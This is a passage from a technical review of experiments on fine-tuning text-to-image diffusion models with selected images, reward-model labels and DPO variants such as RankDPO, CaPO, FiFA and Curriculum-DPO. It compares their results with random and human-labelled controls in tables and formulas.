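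People, rather than a reward model, made the final selection of fine-tuning images for Meta's generator Emu, also from 2023. Its developers pre-trained it on 1.1 billion captioned images, narrowed a huge pool of images with automatic filters, and had annotators choose a few thousand of exceptional quality. People preferred the fine-tuned version to the pre-trained one for visual appeal 82.9% of the time, which shows how much a small set of excellent pictures can change a generator's style. But Emu learned from pictures better than its own, whereas a reward model that filters a generator's output can only select from images the generator already makes.

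### Accepted images against random ones

In November 2026, Xu, Zeng and Zhao published an experiment with the control the earlier studies lacked. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the images described in the previous section, four for each of 2,000 prompts. The program that accepted or rejected these images followed the rules of GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector. The training prompts did not overlap with the benchmark's 553 test prompts.

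They trained five kinds of student, all of which saw only the original prompt:

- The selected version trained on the first accepted image for each prompt.
- The random version trained on a random image for each of the same prompts.
- The DPO version trained on accepted images as winners and rejected ones as losers.
- The labelled version trained on all the images, each with a tag for accepted or rejected.
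- The noise version trained on accepted images paired with the random noise that had produced them.

| Method | GenEval score | Difference from random images |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.678 | −0.049 ± 0.010 |
| Random images | 0.729 | – |
| Accepted images | 0.733 | +0.006 ± 0.008 |
| Accepted images with their noise | 0.742 | +0.014 ± 0.008 |
| Accepted and rejected labels | 0.717 | −0.011 ± 0.009 |
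| DPO, three settings | 0.670–0.683 | −0.044 or lower |
| Original generator, best of four images | 0.860 | – |
| Online reinforcement learning | 0.939 | – |

The differences are averages over prompts with standard errors, so they do not exactly match the subtracted scores. Fine-tuning on accepted images raised the score by 0.055, while fine-tuning on random images raised it by 0.051. Comparing the version trained on accepted images only with the original generator would have made the whole improvement seem due to selection. It is unclear why random images improved the score. Training on this type of prompt may have helped, since the training prompts came from a set made for GenEval.

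Selecting the training images might still have a small effect, since the 95% interval for its benefit runs from about −0.010 to +0.022. Even the upper end is only about an eighth of the 0.182 that the original generator gained when the best of four images counted. The benchmark's own evaluator chose that image, and a developer would not normally have access to it. A more realistic version made up to four attempts, stopped when a small learned verifier accepted an image, and scored 0.799, still well above every student. In contrast, Lee and colleagues found that their fine-tuned generator matched prompts better than selecting among generated images did, but half of their test prompts had appeared in training.

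All three DPO settings ended close to the original generator's score, which is also surprising because the rejected images should have supplied information that the accepted ones lacked. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, since accepted and rejected images for a prompt may differ only in the position or number of objects. The experiment tried only three settings, so better hyperparameters might have worked.

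The random version was still partly selected, because it used the same prompts as the selected version and so left out those for which all four images failed the check. The published acceptance rates imply that about three quarters of its images would have passed. The experiment therefore compared a training set with no failing images to one with about a quarter failing. The information result from the previous section predicts a small difference here.

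### Other studies with unselected images

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, tested selection with many more samples per prompt. Their generator was BAGEL, an open model with 14 billion parameters that can write a plan before producing the image. They sampled 100 plan-image pairs for each of about 3,500 difficult prompts, and a vision-language model scored each image by the probability that it matched the prompt. They compared training on all 357,300 samples, training on only those that scored above 0.5, and training with samples weighted by $e^{5z}$, where $z$ is the score in standard deviations from the mean.

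| Training | GenEval | Long prompts (DPG-Bench) | Text in images (OneIG-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.78 | 84.0 | 0.020 |
| All samples, equal weights | 0.79 | 83.6 | 0.010 |
| Samples above the threshold | 0.78 | 83.8 | 0.009 |
| All samples, weighted | 0.83 | 84.4 | 0.189 |

The threshold gave no advantage over training on all the data, as Xu, Zeng and Zhao also found. Weighting did improve GenEval scores and text rendering. The difference on long prompts is about as large as the variation from scoring the same images twice.

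The choice of scorer also mattered. When ImageReward replaced the vision-language model, weighting reached 0.80 on GenEval and 0.040 on text. In a check against five human annotators, ImageReward ranked images of the same prompt correctly 61% of the time, and the vision-language model 76%.

Weighting may have helped partly by making the image loss larger. The average weight was 73.9, and Chen and colleagues did not divide the image loss by it, so weighted training emphasized images much more relative to text. A cap on the gradient limited this effect. Weighting only the image loss also makes it larger and scored 0.80 on GenEval, which suggests that the larger loss doesn't explain the full rise to 0.83.

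The team also trained BAGEL on the images alone, without the written plans. The text score was 0.444 with equal weights and 0.475 with reward weights, compared with a published score of 0.244 for the original model. As with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, most of the apparent improvement occurred without selection, although different generation settings may account for some of it.

In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) selected fine-tuning images using three scorers that predict human taste: HPSv2.1, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor. A language model rewrote each of 10,000 prompts several times, and Stable Diffusion XL made images from the originals and the rewrites. The team kept groups of images in which a rewrite had produced a better image than the original prompt, according to the scorers. This left 2,312 images, which they ranked by a weighted sum of the three scores. During fine-tuning,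 each image's weight was its score relative to others for the same prompt, so a below-average image could have a negative weight.

| Training images | Steps | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-scoring | 200 | 33.23 | 6.13 | 1.138 |
| 500 random | 500 | 33.10 | 6.07 | 1.110 |
| 500 lowest-scoring | 500 | 31.86 | 5.94 | 1.040 |
| All 2,312 | 1,000 | 32.20 | 6.08 | 0.987 |

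Sun and colleagues conclude that a small set of top images works best. The comparison between the random and lowest-scoring sets is more informative because both runs used 500 images and 500 steps. Random images did better on all three scores, including ImageReward, which was not used to select the images. This suggests the selection scores were of some use, at least for avoiding the worst images. The top 100 images gave only a small further improvement, and those runs also differed in the number of images and steps.

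Even the lowest-scoring set seems to have improved the generator a great deal. Elsewhere in the paper, the original Stable Diffusion XL scores 27.95 on HPSv2.1 and 0.649 on ImageReward for the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. All four sets had passed the first filter, so none was a sample of ordinary output. The training also paired images made from rewritten prompts with the original, shorter prompts. This can teach a generator to treat a short prompt as if it were a detailed one, which could raise the scores without any ranking of images. Testing that would require training on random images from before the filter, made with the same rewritten prompts. No people judged the results.

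### Possible reasons for the better results

The simplest explanation for the gap between the early successes and the null result is that the early studies had no random control. In every experiment that included an unselected or random set, except weighted training on BAGEL with written plans, training on that set worked as well or nearly as well as training on the selected one. The gains over the original generator that the 2023 studies reported may therefore have come mainly from extra training. The missing control can't explain the failures that Xu and colleagues found, where selection recipes left the generator worse than before.

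Mild selection may also have contributed to the null results. Four samples per prompt give little to choose from. Chen and colleagues sampled 100, but their threshold accepted 57% of the images, which moves the distribution by only 0.56 nats. Keeping the best of 100 images would move it by 3.6 nats if no scores were tied, but neither experiment tested such strict selection against a random control. Stricter selection may bring diminishing returns, however. In language-model experiments by Dong and colleagues, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 candidates and only to 2.33 with 32.

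The source of the images probably matters more. Emu was fine-tuned on real pictures of exceptional quality. Training on Pick-a-Pic winners helped only the weaker of Wallace and colleagues' two generators. Dong and colleagues saw a similar pattern with text, where a small language model reached a reward of 0.74 when trained on a larger model's best answers, but 0.21 when trained on its own best answers. A stronger source can't explain every positive result, though, since Lee and colleagues, RichHF and DreamSync all used the generator's own images.

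Visual appeal may also be easier to learn from selected images than correctness. Images that people find attractive often share features such as good lighting and clear composition, so a few hundred examples can all change a generator's output in similar ways. Correct images of two cups and of five birds have much less in common. Emu's large improvement in visual appeal fits this explanation, as does the difference between random and low-scoring images in *CRAFT*. But no experiment here compares selecting for visual appeal with selecting for correctness on the same generator and prompts.

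The result of Xu, Zeng and Zhao applies only partly to reward models trained on human preferences. Their program followed the same rules as the benchmark, so label errors can't explain why selection failed. A preference model makes more mistakes, especially when comparing images from the same generator, and this should make selection less effective. However, its scores are graded, so it can be used to select a top image for every prompt, including those where all four images pass or all four fail the program's check. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a simple filter for counts, colours and positions won't help much, but weak evidence about selection for visual appeal.

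A direct test would fine-tune one version of a generator on the image a preference model scores highest among many for each prompt, and a control version on a random image from the same group. Both versions would need the same number of images and training steps. People would have to judge the outputs, because the preference model would give higher scores to the version trained on images it had selected. Fine-tuning a third version on low-scoring images would show whether the scores matter at all, as it did in *CRAFT*. The random control requires only one more fine-tuning run, since the images already exist.

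## Experiments on who labels the pairs: people, one scorer or several

Either people or a reward model can choose the winner in each DPO pair. To measure how much the labeler matters, researchers would have to change only the labels and have people compare the resulting generators. Most studies have changed the images along with the labels.

### Two sets of labels for the same images

In 2023, Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on human choices from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, after removing the ties, which made up about 12% of the comparisons. The images in the dataset came from a test version of Stable Diffusion XL and from Dreamlike, a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each test prompt, five people compared the trained generator with the original, and the majority vote decided the winner. The trained version won on 70.0% of PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 prompts,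 and on 64.7% of another set of 3,200.

DPO worked here even though fine-tuning on the winners alone had made Stable Diffusion XL worse. DPO learns from the difference between winner and loser, which can be informative even when both images are mediocre.

In a smaller experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team kept the Pick-a-Pic image pairs but chose the winner of each pair with PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP or an aesthetic predictor. In automatic tests, training on labels from PickScore or HPSv2 improved both visual appeal and the match to the prompt, while labels from the aesthetic predictor improved appeal but weakened the match. When people judged images for PartiPrompts, the version trained on PickScore's labels had a win rate of 63.3%, compared with 59.8% for the version trained on the human labels.

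Machine labels could plausibly work better than the human choices they imitate, because PickScore predicts the common preference while each Pick-a-Pic label records one user's choice. Wallace and colleagues describe the relabelling as data cleaning. But PickScore was trained on the first version of the same dataset, so the experiment does not show that developers can do without human choices. The 3.5-point gap is also only about twice the sampling error for 1,632 prompts. Later studies have mostly labelled new images instead of relabelling old ones.

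### One ranking from five scorers

In 2024, Karthik and colleagues built a preference dataset without any new human labels. They also introduced RankDPO, a version of DPO that learns from a ranking of several images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take about 58,000 prompts from the second version of Pick-a-Pic and generate one image for each prompt with each of four generators (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade).
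2. Score all 232,000 images with five models. Four of them, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS, learned from human preferences. The fifth, VQAScore, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.
3. For each scorer, compare every image with the other three images for its prompt. Each image takes part in 15 comparisons, and the share it wins is $\phi$.
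4. Rank the four images by $\phi$. The best has rank $\tau=1$.
5. Train on all six pairs, giving more weight to pairs that differ more in rank and in share of wins.

Counting wins avoids having to put the five scorers on a common scale. The loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\text{ above }j}\Delta_{ij}\,\ln\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_\theta^i-e_{\text{ref}}^i)-(e_\theta^j-e_{\text{ref}}^j)\big]\Big),$$

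$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\phi_i}-2^{\phi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

The logarithm is the ordinary diffusion DPO term for images $i$ and $j$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is its weight. Suppose the four images win 14, 9, 5 and 2 of their 15 comparisons each. The pair of first and last images then gets 44% of the total weight, first and third 31%, and first and second 14%. The three pairs without the top image share the remaining 12%, so training concentrates on what separates the best image from the rest.

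The dataset cost roughly $200. Most of that went on generating images, and scoring them cost less than $20. The figure of nearly $50,000 for human labels is an estimate based on five cents per comparison, since Pick-a-Pic's labellers were volunteers. Training Stable Diffusion XL with RankDPO took 6 GPU-days, compared with 30 for DPO on the human-labelled set.

The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion XL on DPG-Bench, a set of long prompts. A vision-language model answers questions about each image to measure how well it matches the prompt, and another model rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

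| Training data | Loss | Match to prompt | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| New images, random labels | DPO | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Pick-a-Pic images, human labels | DPO | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| New images, HPSv2.1 labels | DPO | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| New images, labels from five scorers | DPO | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| New images, ranking from five scorers | RankDPO | 79.26 | 0.81 |

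Replacing random labels with labels from five scorers, on the same new images, raised the match by 3.2 points. Labels therefore mattered here, unlike in the fine-tuning experiments, where random images worked about as well as selected ones. Using five scorers instead of one raised the match by 0.8 points but slightly lowered visual quality, and the ranking loss added another 0.4 points to the match. These smaller differences are weak evidence, because even random labels raised the match by a point.

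The comparison with human labels is harder to interpret because the human-labelled images were older and smaller. When all four images for each prompt came from Stable Diffusion XL, RankDPO still scored 78.40 for matching the prompt, but only 0.74 for visual quality, the same as with the human-labelled data. Most of the visual quality advantage therefore seems to have come from the other generators' images. People who compared outputs for 450 DPG-Bench prompts preferred the RankDPO version to both the original and the version trained on human labels.

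RankDPO also improved Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although that model's developers had already trained it with DPO on three million human preferences. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.70 to 0.74, and its prompt-alignment score on DPG-Bench rose from 85.54 to 86.78.

### When the scores conflict

Adding or averaging scores can hide disagreement between them. An image can have the higher total because it is much more attractive, even if it follows the prompt less well, and DPO then trains the generator towards both the attractiveness and the weaker prompt-following. Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to examine 10,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic and found biases on several of VisionReward's detailed criteria. Stable Diffusion XL also showed such biases after DPO training on Pick-a-Pic.

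VisionReward uses a dominance rule to select preference pairs. It groups its questions about still images into five dimensions: match to the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. A pair enters the dataset only if one image scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. The team generated eight images with Stable Diffusion XL for each of 63,165 prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt, or about 1.77 million. They kept about 760,000 of these (43%). If the dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one image would win on all five in only one pair out of 16. Many of the dimensions must therefore be correlated or produce ties, so the rule is less strict than it sounds.

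Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, handle conflict differently. Their method, CaPO, first turns each scorer's raw scores into expected win rates. For $N$ images of the same prompt with scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the win rate of image $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The four kettle images have scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1, which give win rates of 0.81, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.19. Win rates range from 0 to 1 for every scorer, so a scorer with a wide range of raw scores no longer dominates the others.

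CaPO then picks winners from the best front and losers from the worst. An image is in the best front if no other image is at least as good on every scorer and better on at least one. It is in the worst front if no other image is at least as bad on every scorer and worse on at least one.

Suppose three images have these win rates from two scorers:

| Image | Match to prompt | Visual appeal | Average |
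|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| G | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Choosing the images with the highest and lowest average scores would pair E with G, although G is more attractive than E, so training would push the generator towards less attractive images. VisionReward's rule allows only F over G, the one pair without conflicting scores. CaPO puts E and F in the best front and G in the worst, so it can also pair F with G. CaPO's written description would allow E over G as well, but a diagram in the paper shows some pairs across the two fronts being rejected, apparently those with conflicting scores. With larger pools, VisionReward's rule also keeps pairs from the middle of the range if their scores don't conflict, while CaPO uses only the best and worst fronts.

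The losses also differ. VisionReward's pairs are used for ordinary DPO, which considers only which image won. CaPO uses a squared error, like IPO, to pull the generator's margin towards the difference between the two images' average win rates. This target would be 0.20 for F over G, and 0.61 for A over D in the kettle example, so a narrow win has less effect than a clear one.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, using 100,000 prompts and 16 images per prompt made by the generator being trained. The scorers were MPS for general preference, VQAScore for the match to the prompt, and VILA for aesthetics. The table shows how often each trained version beat the original according to the same three scorers. The merged version averages the weights of three generators, each trained with one scorer.

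| Method, with the CaPO loss | XL: MPS | XL: VQAScore | XL: VILA | 3 Medium: MPS | 3 Medium: VQAScore | 3 Medium: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest sum | 61.2% | 52.5% | 75.0% | 57.8% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Merged generators | 59.4% | 52.8% | 77.6% | 59.4% | 54.9% | 67.6% |
| Best against worst front | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% |

Choosing pairs from the fronts did at least as well as summing on every measure, with the largest gain in aesthetics. But giving some noise levels more weight in the loss raised the three win rates for Stable Diffusion XL by 4.7, 2.8 and 8.4 points, more than the fronts added over summing. An improvement credited to a new way of choosing pairs can therefore easily come from a change in the training recipe.

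Xu and colleagues compared the dominance rule with a single total score from the same reward model, using 760,000 and 780,000 pairs respectively. The dominance rule gave a higher aesthetic score (5.72 against 5.66) and a higher PickScore (22.51 against 22.23), while two other automatic scores were equal. Stricter versions did not help. In a test on a video generator with 5,000 pairs per rule, the VisionReward score was 4.57 when the preferred video had to be at least as good on every dimension, and 4.51 when it had to be at least as good on every individual question. The generator scored 4.30 before this training.

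CaPO combines scorers so that gains on one don't come at the expense of another. Its experiments with one scorer at a time show this problem. Stable Diffusion XL trained with DPO on VILA's labels beat the original model 81.8% of the time on VILA but only 46.4% of the time on VQAScore. When trained on VQAScore's labels, it beat the original only 50.6% of the time even on VQAScore. These results support the idea that generators learn visual appeal from selected images more easily than correctness, although win rates on different scorers are not strictly comparable.

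### Machine-labelled data against human-labelled data

VisionReward's main experiment compared three similarly sized sets of pairs. The first was the 760,000 pairs described above. For the second, HPSv2 labelled 770,000 pairs from the same pool of images. The third had 780,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, covering 57,674 prompts. All three training runs used the same settings, with about 3,000 steps and 256 pairs per step.

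| Labels | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore | Composition | Quality | Fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.273 | 5.463 | 0.282 | 22.25 | 0.755 | 0.550 | 0.009 | −0.008 |
| Human | 0.279 | 5.511 | 0.286 | 22.45 | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.009 | −0.009 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 5.599 | 0.292 | 22.58 | 0.874 | 0.630 | 0.010 | −0.004 |
| VisionReward | 0.279 | 5.612 | 0.289 | 22.61 | 0.894 | 0.670 | 0.017 | −0.001 |

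VisionReward produced the scores in the last four columns, so the lead there of the version trained on its labels is weak evidence. HPSv2 also gave its highest score to the version trained on its own labels. On CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, the version trained on human labels scored as well as the one trained on VisionReward's. People also compared images made from the prompts of DrawBench, a small test set, and preferred the version trained with VisionReward most. They could declare a tie, and their instructions covered composition, quality, realism, safety and the match to the prompt.

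The human-labelled pairs contained images from older generators, while both machine-labelled sets contained new images from Stable Diffusion XL. The experiment therefore shows that the machine-labelled datasets were better, but it doesn't show that their labels were better. The comparison between HPSv2 and VisionReward is fairer because their images came from the same pool, although the rules for choosing pairs still differed.

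Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison, using PickScore to choose the best and worst of 16 new images for each Pick-a-Pic prompt. With the DPO loss, the machine-labelled and human-labelled versions scored almost the same on PickScore (22.74 and 22.71) and the same on MPS (11.59). On VQAScore, which measures how well images match their prompts, the machine-labelled version scored 0.825, no better than the original model's 0.826, while the human-labelled version scored 0.834. CaPO's own loss raised the VQAScore to 0.838. In a test with 200 prompts and five raters per pair, people chose CaPO's images over those of the human-labelled version 52% of the time, which is within sampling error of an even split.

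A general vision-language model can also label images without training on preference data. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, used GPT-4 Vision to build VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million preference choices over images from several generators. GPT-4 Vision gave each image a score and a written reason on four aspects: following the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness. The average of the four scores determined which image was preferred. The model's choices agreed with people's more often when it scored images than when it ranked them directly, and less often when the team made its answers more random. On two human-labelled datasets, GPT-4 Vision matched people's choices about 70% of the time.

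The team then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a variant of DPO on VisionPrefer and on three human-labelled datasets. People judged the VisionPrefer version better than or equal to each of the others in more than half of comparisons. A version could meet this standard while losing more often than it wins, for example by winning 30% of comparisons, tying 25% and losing 45%. People also saw only the 3 images out of 64 that reward models had picked as best, so the result depended partly on that selection. GPT-4 Vision is long out of date, and newer general models agree with people more often on harder tests.

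The aspects that the annotator considers can still have a clear effect. Harmlessness was one of the four scores in VisionPrefer. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on VisionPrefer and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly rather than through a dataset of pairs. On prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, a detector flagged 4.4% of the outputs, compared with 21.1% after training with HPSv2 and 22.3% with PickScore.

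The five comparisons with human labels kept different things fixed:

| Study | Prompts | Images | Human-labelled pairs | Machine-labelled pairs | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Same | Same | About 850,000 | About the same | People |
| Karthik and colleagues | Same | Different | About 850,000 | Up to 348,000 | Automatic tests, people |
| Xu and colleagues | Different | Different | 780,000 | 760,000 and 770,000 | Scorers, people |
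| Lee and colleagues | Same | Different | About 850,000 | About 58,000 | Scorers, people |
| Wu and colleagues | Different | Different | 25,000 to 851,000 | 1.2 million | People |

Only Wallace and colleagues tested the labels separately from the images, and they used one outdated generator and a scorer trained on the same community's choices. The other four studies compared two practical options for a developer with a new generator: training on an old human-labelled dataset or on new images labelled by machine. The new machine-labelled images usually gave results at least as good. None of these studies also had people label the new images, so they do not show whether human labels would have been better still.

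### Scorers that suit one generator but not another

*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) controlled more variables than most of these studies, but compared scorers only with one another. It used two inpainting generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Each generator made 16 candidates for every prompt and masked picture, and each of nine scorers picked the best and worst to form a pair. The study also tested randomly chosen pairs and an ensemble that averaged each candidate's rank across the scorers. The default training settings for each generator were the same for every scorer. GPT-4 then rated the results for aesthetics, structure and match to the prompt on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench.

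| Source of labels | BrushNet: BrushBench | BrushNet: EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill: BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill: EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

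Random pairs brought no improvement, so the gains came from the scorers' choices. PickScore was the best labeller for BrushNet but did little for FLUX.1 Fill, where HPSv2 was best. The researchers attribute this to the two scorers' opposite biases. In their examples, HPSv2 led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, and PickScore to darker, simpler ones with muted colours. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so HPSv2 made them garish while PickScore toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures were plain and benefited from HPSv2.

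These biases may not carry over to other settings. In the *HPSv3* paper's experiment with repeated selection, PickScore led to oversaturated images. A developer would therefore have to test a scorer on the particular generator rather than rely on its accuracy on a public benchmark. HPSv3 is more accurate than PickScore on every test of human choices in the earlier table, but it was the weaker labeller for BrushNet.

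The ensemble was never the best labeller in GPT-4's ratings, but it was close to the best in three of the four columns. When the researchers increased the number of candidates or the amount of training data, GPT-4's ratings eventually fell sharply with HPSv2's labels, even though the scores from other reward models kept rising. The ratings did not show this decline with the ensemble's labels.

Thirty volunteers compared the final ensemble-trained versions with the originals. They preferred the trained FLUX.1 Fill in 45% of comparisons and called 40% ties. For BrushNet, the figures were 40% and 43%. The volunteers did not compare versions trained with different scorers, so the ranking of the scorers depends on GPT-4's evaluations.

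## Experiments on which images are paired and how fresh they are

After choosing a labeller, a developer must decide which images to pair. Sixteen candidates for a prompt give 120 possible pairs, from near-ties to obvious mismatches. The developer must also decide whether to build all the pairs before training or keep making new ones as the generator changes.

### Selecting pairs with a wide margin

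Human-labelled datasets contain many close calls. By PickScore's estimate, most pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic have a narrow margin, so another person might well have chosen the other image. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called FiFA that picks out a small subset of such a dataset. It gives every pair an importance score:

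$$f=|r_w-r_l|+\alpha\,q(c)+\gamma\,\ln\|c-c_k\| .$$

The first term is the PickScore margin between the winner and the loser. A language model assigns the rating $q(c)$, from 0 to 10, based on whether the prompt is clear, suitably difficult and free of harmful content. The last term grows with the distance between the prompt $c$ and its $k$-th nearest neighbour $c_k$ in the dataset, which favours unusual prompts over near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5 and kept the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs. They allowed at most five pairs per prompt, doubling that limit if too few pairs remained.

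The two prompt terms counteract a side effect of selecting pairs by margin. The prompts for the pairs with the widest margins were rated lower on average than those in the full dataset (5.71 against 6.81) and used a narrower vocabulary.

The table shows results on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Generator | Training pairs | GPU-hours | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | – | 20.82 | 26.26 | 5.32 |
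| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All 850,000 | 56 | 21.19 | 26.37 | 5.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5,000 from FiFA | 14 | 21.64 | 26.95 | 5.52 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | – | 22.23 | 26.85 | 5.83 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | All 850,000 | 1,760 | 22.73 | 27.32 | 5.82 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 5,000 from FiFA | 18 | 22.76 | 27.42 | 5.89 |

People also compared the two trained versions of Stable Diffusion XL on 400 prompts, with three annotators per prompt. They preferred the FiFA version 54.8% of the time and the version trained on all the pairs 37.0% of the time.

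The training settings differed as well as the data, so selection may not explain the whole result. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team trained on the selected pairs with ten times the learning rate and one-sixteenth the batch size. For Stable Diffusion XL, they compared their own short training run with an existing public checkpoint. An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives more direct evidence about the margin, because it compared small subsets of the same dataset. Selecting pairs with wide margins worked much better than selecting at random, and selecting narrow margins worked worst. Selecting on prompt quality or variety alone made little difference. However, the team used PickScore both to measure the margins and to evaluate the results of this ablation.

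The formula can rank a pair just as high when its PickScore margin strongly contradicts the human label as when it matches, because the formula uses the margin's absolute value and keeps the human label. It also uses a single score, unlike the rules of VisionReward and CaPO, so a wide margin in visual appeal can hide a loss in prompt-following.

The prompt rating clearly affected safety. Yang and colleagues generated images for three neutral prompts, such as "a woman standing", and labelled the harmful ones by hand. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic increased harmful images by at least 30% for each prompt, while training on the FiFA subset reduced them below the original generator's level.

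### Introducing easy pairs first

Close pairs may still be useful later in training, once the generator has learned the obvious differences. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-DPO++*, tested this idea by changing the order of the pairs:

1. Generate 500 images for each prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Sort the possible pairs into five groups by margin, leaving out the closest ones.
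3. Train with DPO on the group with the widest margins for 400 steps, then add the next group, and so on.

For the four kettle images, training would start with the pair A and D and add the pair B and C last. The ordering affects only the first 1,600 of the 10,000 training steps, after which training uses all five groups.

The "++" version also gradually increases how much of the generator can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Training starts with very small matrices in a few layers, and both the matrix size and the number of layers increase as the pairs get harder. This is meant to keep the generator from overfitting to easy pairs before it sees harder ones.

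The next table covers the 200 DrawBench prompts and two generators, Stable Diffusion and a Latent Consistency Model (LCM). The LCM is a faster model derived from Stable Diffusion that needs only eight steps. Each column is a separate set of training runs in which the same scorer labelled the pairs and judged the result. The text score compares the prompt with an automatic caption of the image. DDPO is an online reinforcement learning method from 2023.

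| Training | LCM: text | LCM: aesthetic | LCM: HPSv2 | SD: text | SD: aesthetic | SD: HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 5.80 | 0.261 | 0.600 | 5.43 | 0.265 |
| DDPO | 0.572 | 6.01 | 0.280 | 0.602 | 5.67 | 0.267 |
| DPO, random order | 0.572 | 6.04 | 0.281 | 0.608 | 5.62 | 0.267 |
| DPO, easy pairs first | 0.581 | 6.18 | 0.285 | 0.623 | 5.71 | 0.268 |
| Easy pairs first, growing capacity | 0.586 | 6.36 | 0.290 | 0.625 | 5.89 | 0.296 |

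Starting with easy pairs improved every score with the same number of training steps. Leaving out the closest pairs may account for part of the gain. For Stable Diffusion, the last row may also reflect extra capacity, because the paper gives a final LoRA rank of 16 for the growing version and 8 for the other methods. For the LCM, both ranks are 64. The scores measure how highly the generators' reward models rated the images, and people might not see an improvement.

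### Building the difference into a pair

A developer can also create a pair whose difference is known in advance, rather than selecting and ordering images that differ by chance. In Rich Preference Optimization, a vision-language model critiques a generated image, and an editing model revises the image accordingly. For the kettle prompt, the critique might be that the kettle is on the wrong side. The edited image is then labeled as preferred over the original. This label can be wrong if the critique is wrong, or if the editing model fails to make the change or damages the rest of the picture.

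OSPO (object-centric self-improving preference optimisation) builds pairs of nearly identical images that differ in the objects the prompt asked for. For example, one image might show two blue cups and the other three. The method then discards pairs where it is unclear which image fits the prompt better. The remaining pairs make the relevant difference clear, but they also raise the risk of likelihood displacement.

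Croitoru and colleagues built pairs more simply, generating the loser with part of the prompt's numerical representation blanked out and always treating the image from the complete prompt as the winner. Training began with 90% blanked out and moved down to 10%. On DrawBench, this raised Stable Diffusion's text score from 0.600 to 0.624, as much as ordered pairs from a reward model. On a set of simpler prompts about animals, the score reached 0.746, compared with 0.770 with the reward model. The LCM gained much less, from 0.560 to 0.567 on DrawBench.

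### Real photographs as winners

A winner from a generator may have visible faults of its own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, therefore used professional photographs as winners and damaged copies of them as losers. They started with 25,096 photographs from HPD v3. A program found the most eye-catching part of each picture, and the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting model painted it again, usually worse. Three filters reduced the set to 512 pairs:

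- a colour filter removed photographs with below-average colourfulness;
- a PickScore filter removed pairs in which the photograph scored less than 0.02 above its damaged copy;
- the final selection kept the photographs with the highest PickScores.

Training began with a warm-up in which the generator learned to make the photographs more likely relative to its own fresh outputs. It then continued with ordinary DPO on the damaged pairs. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

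| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 2.92 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
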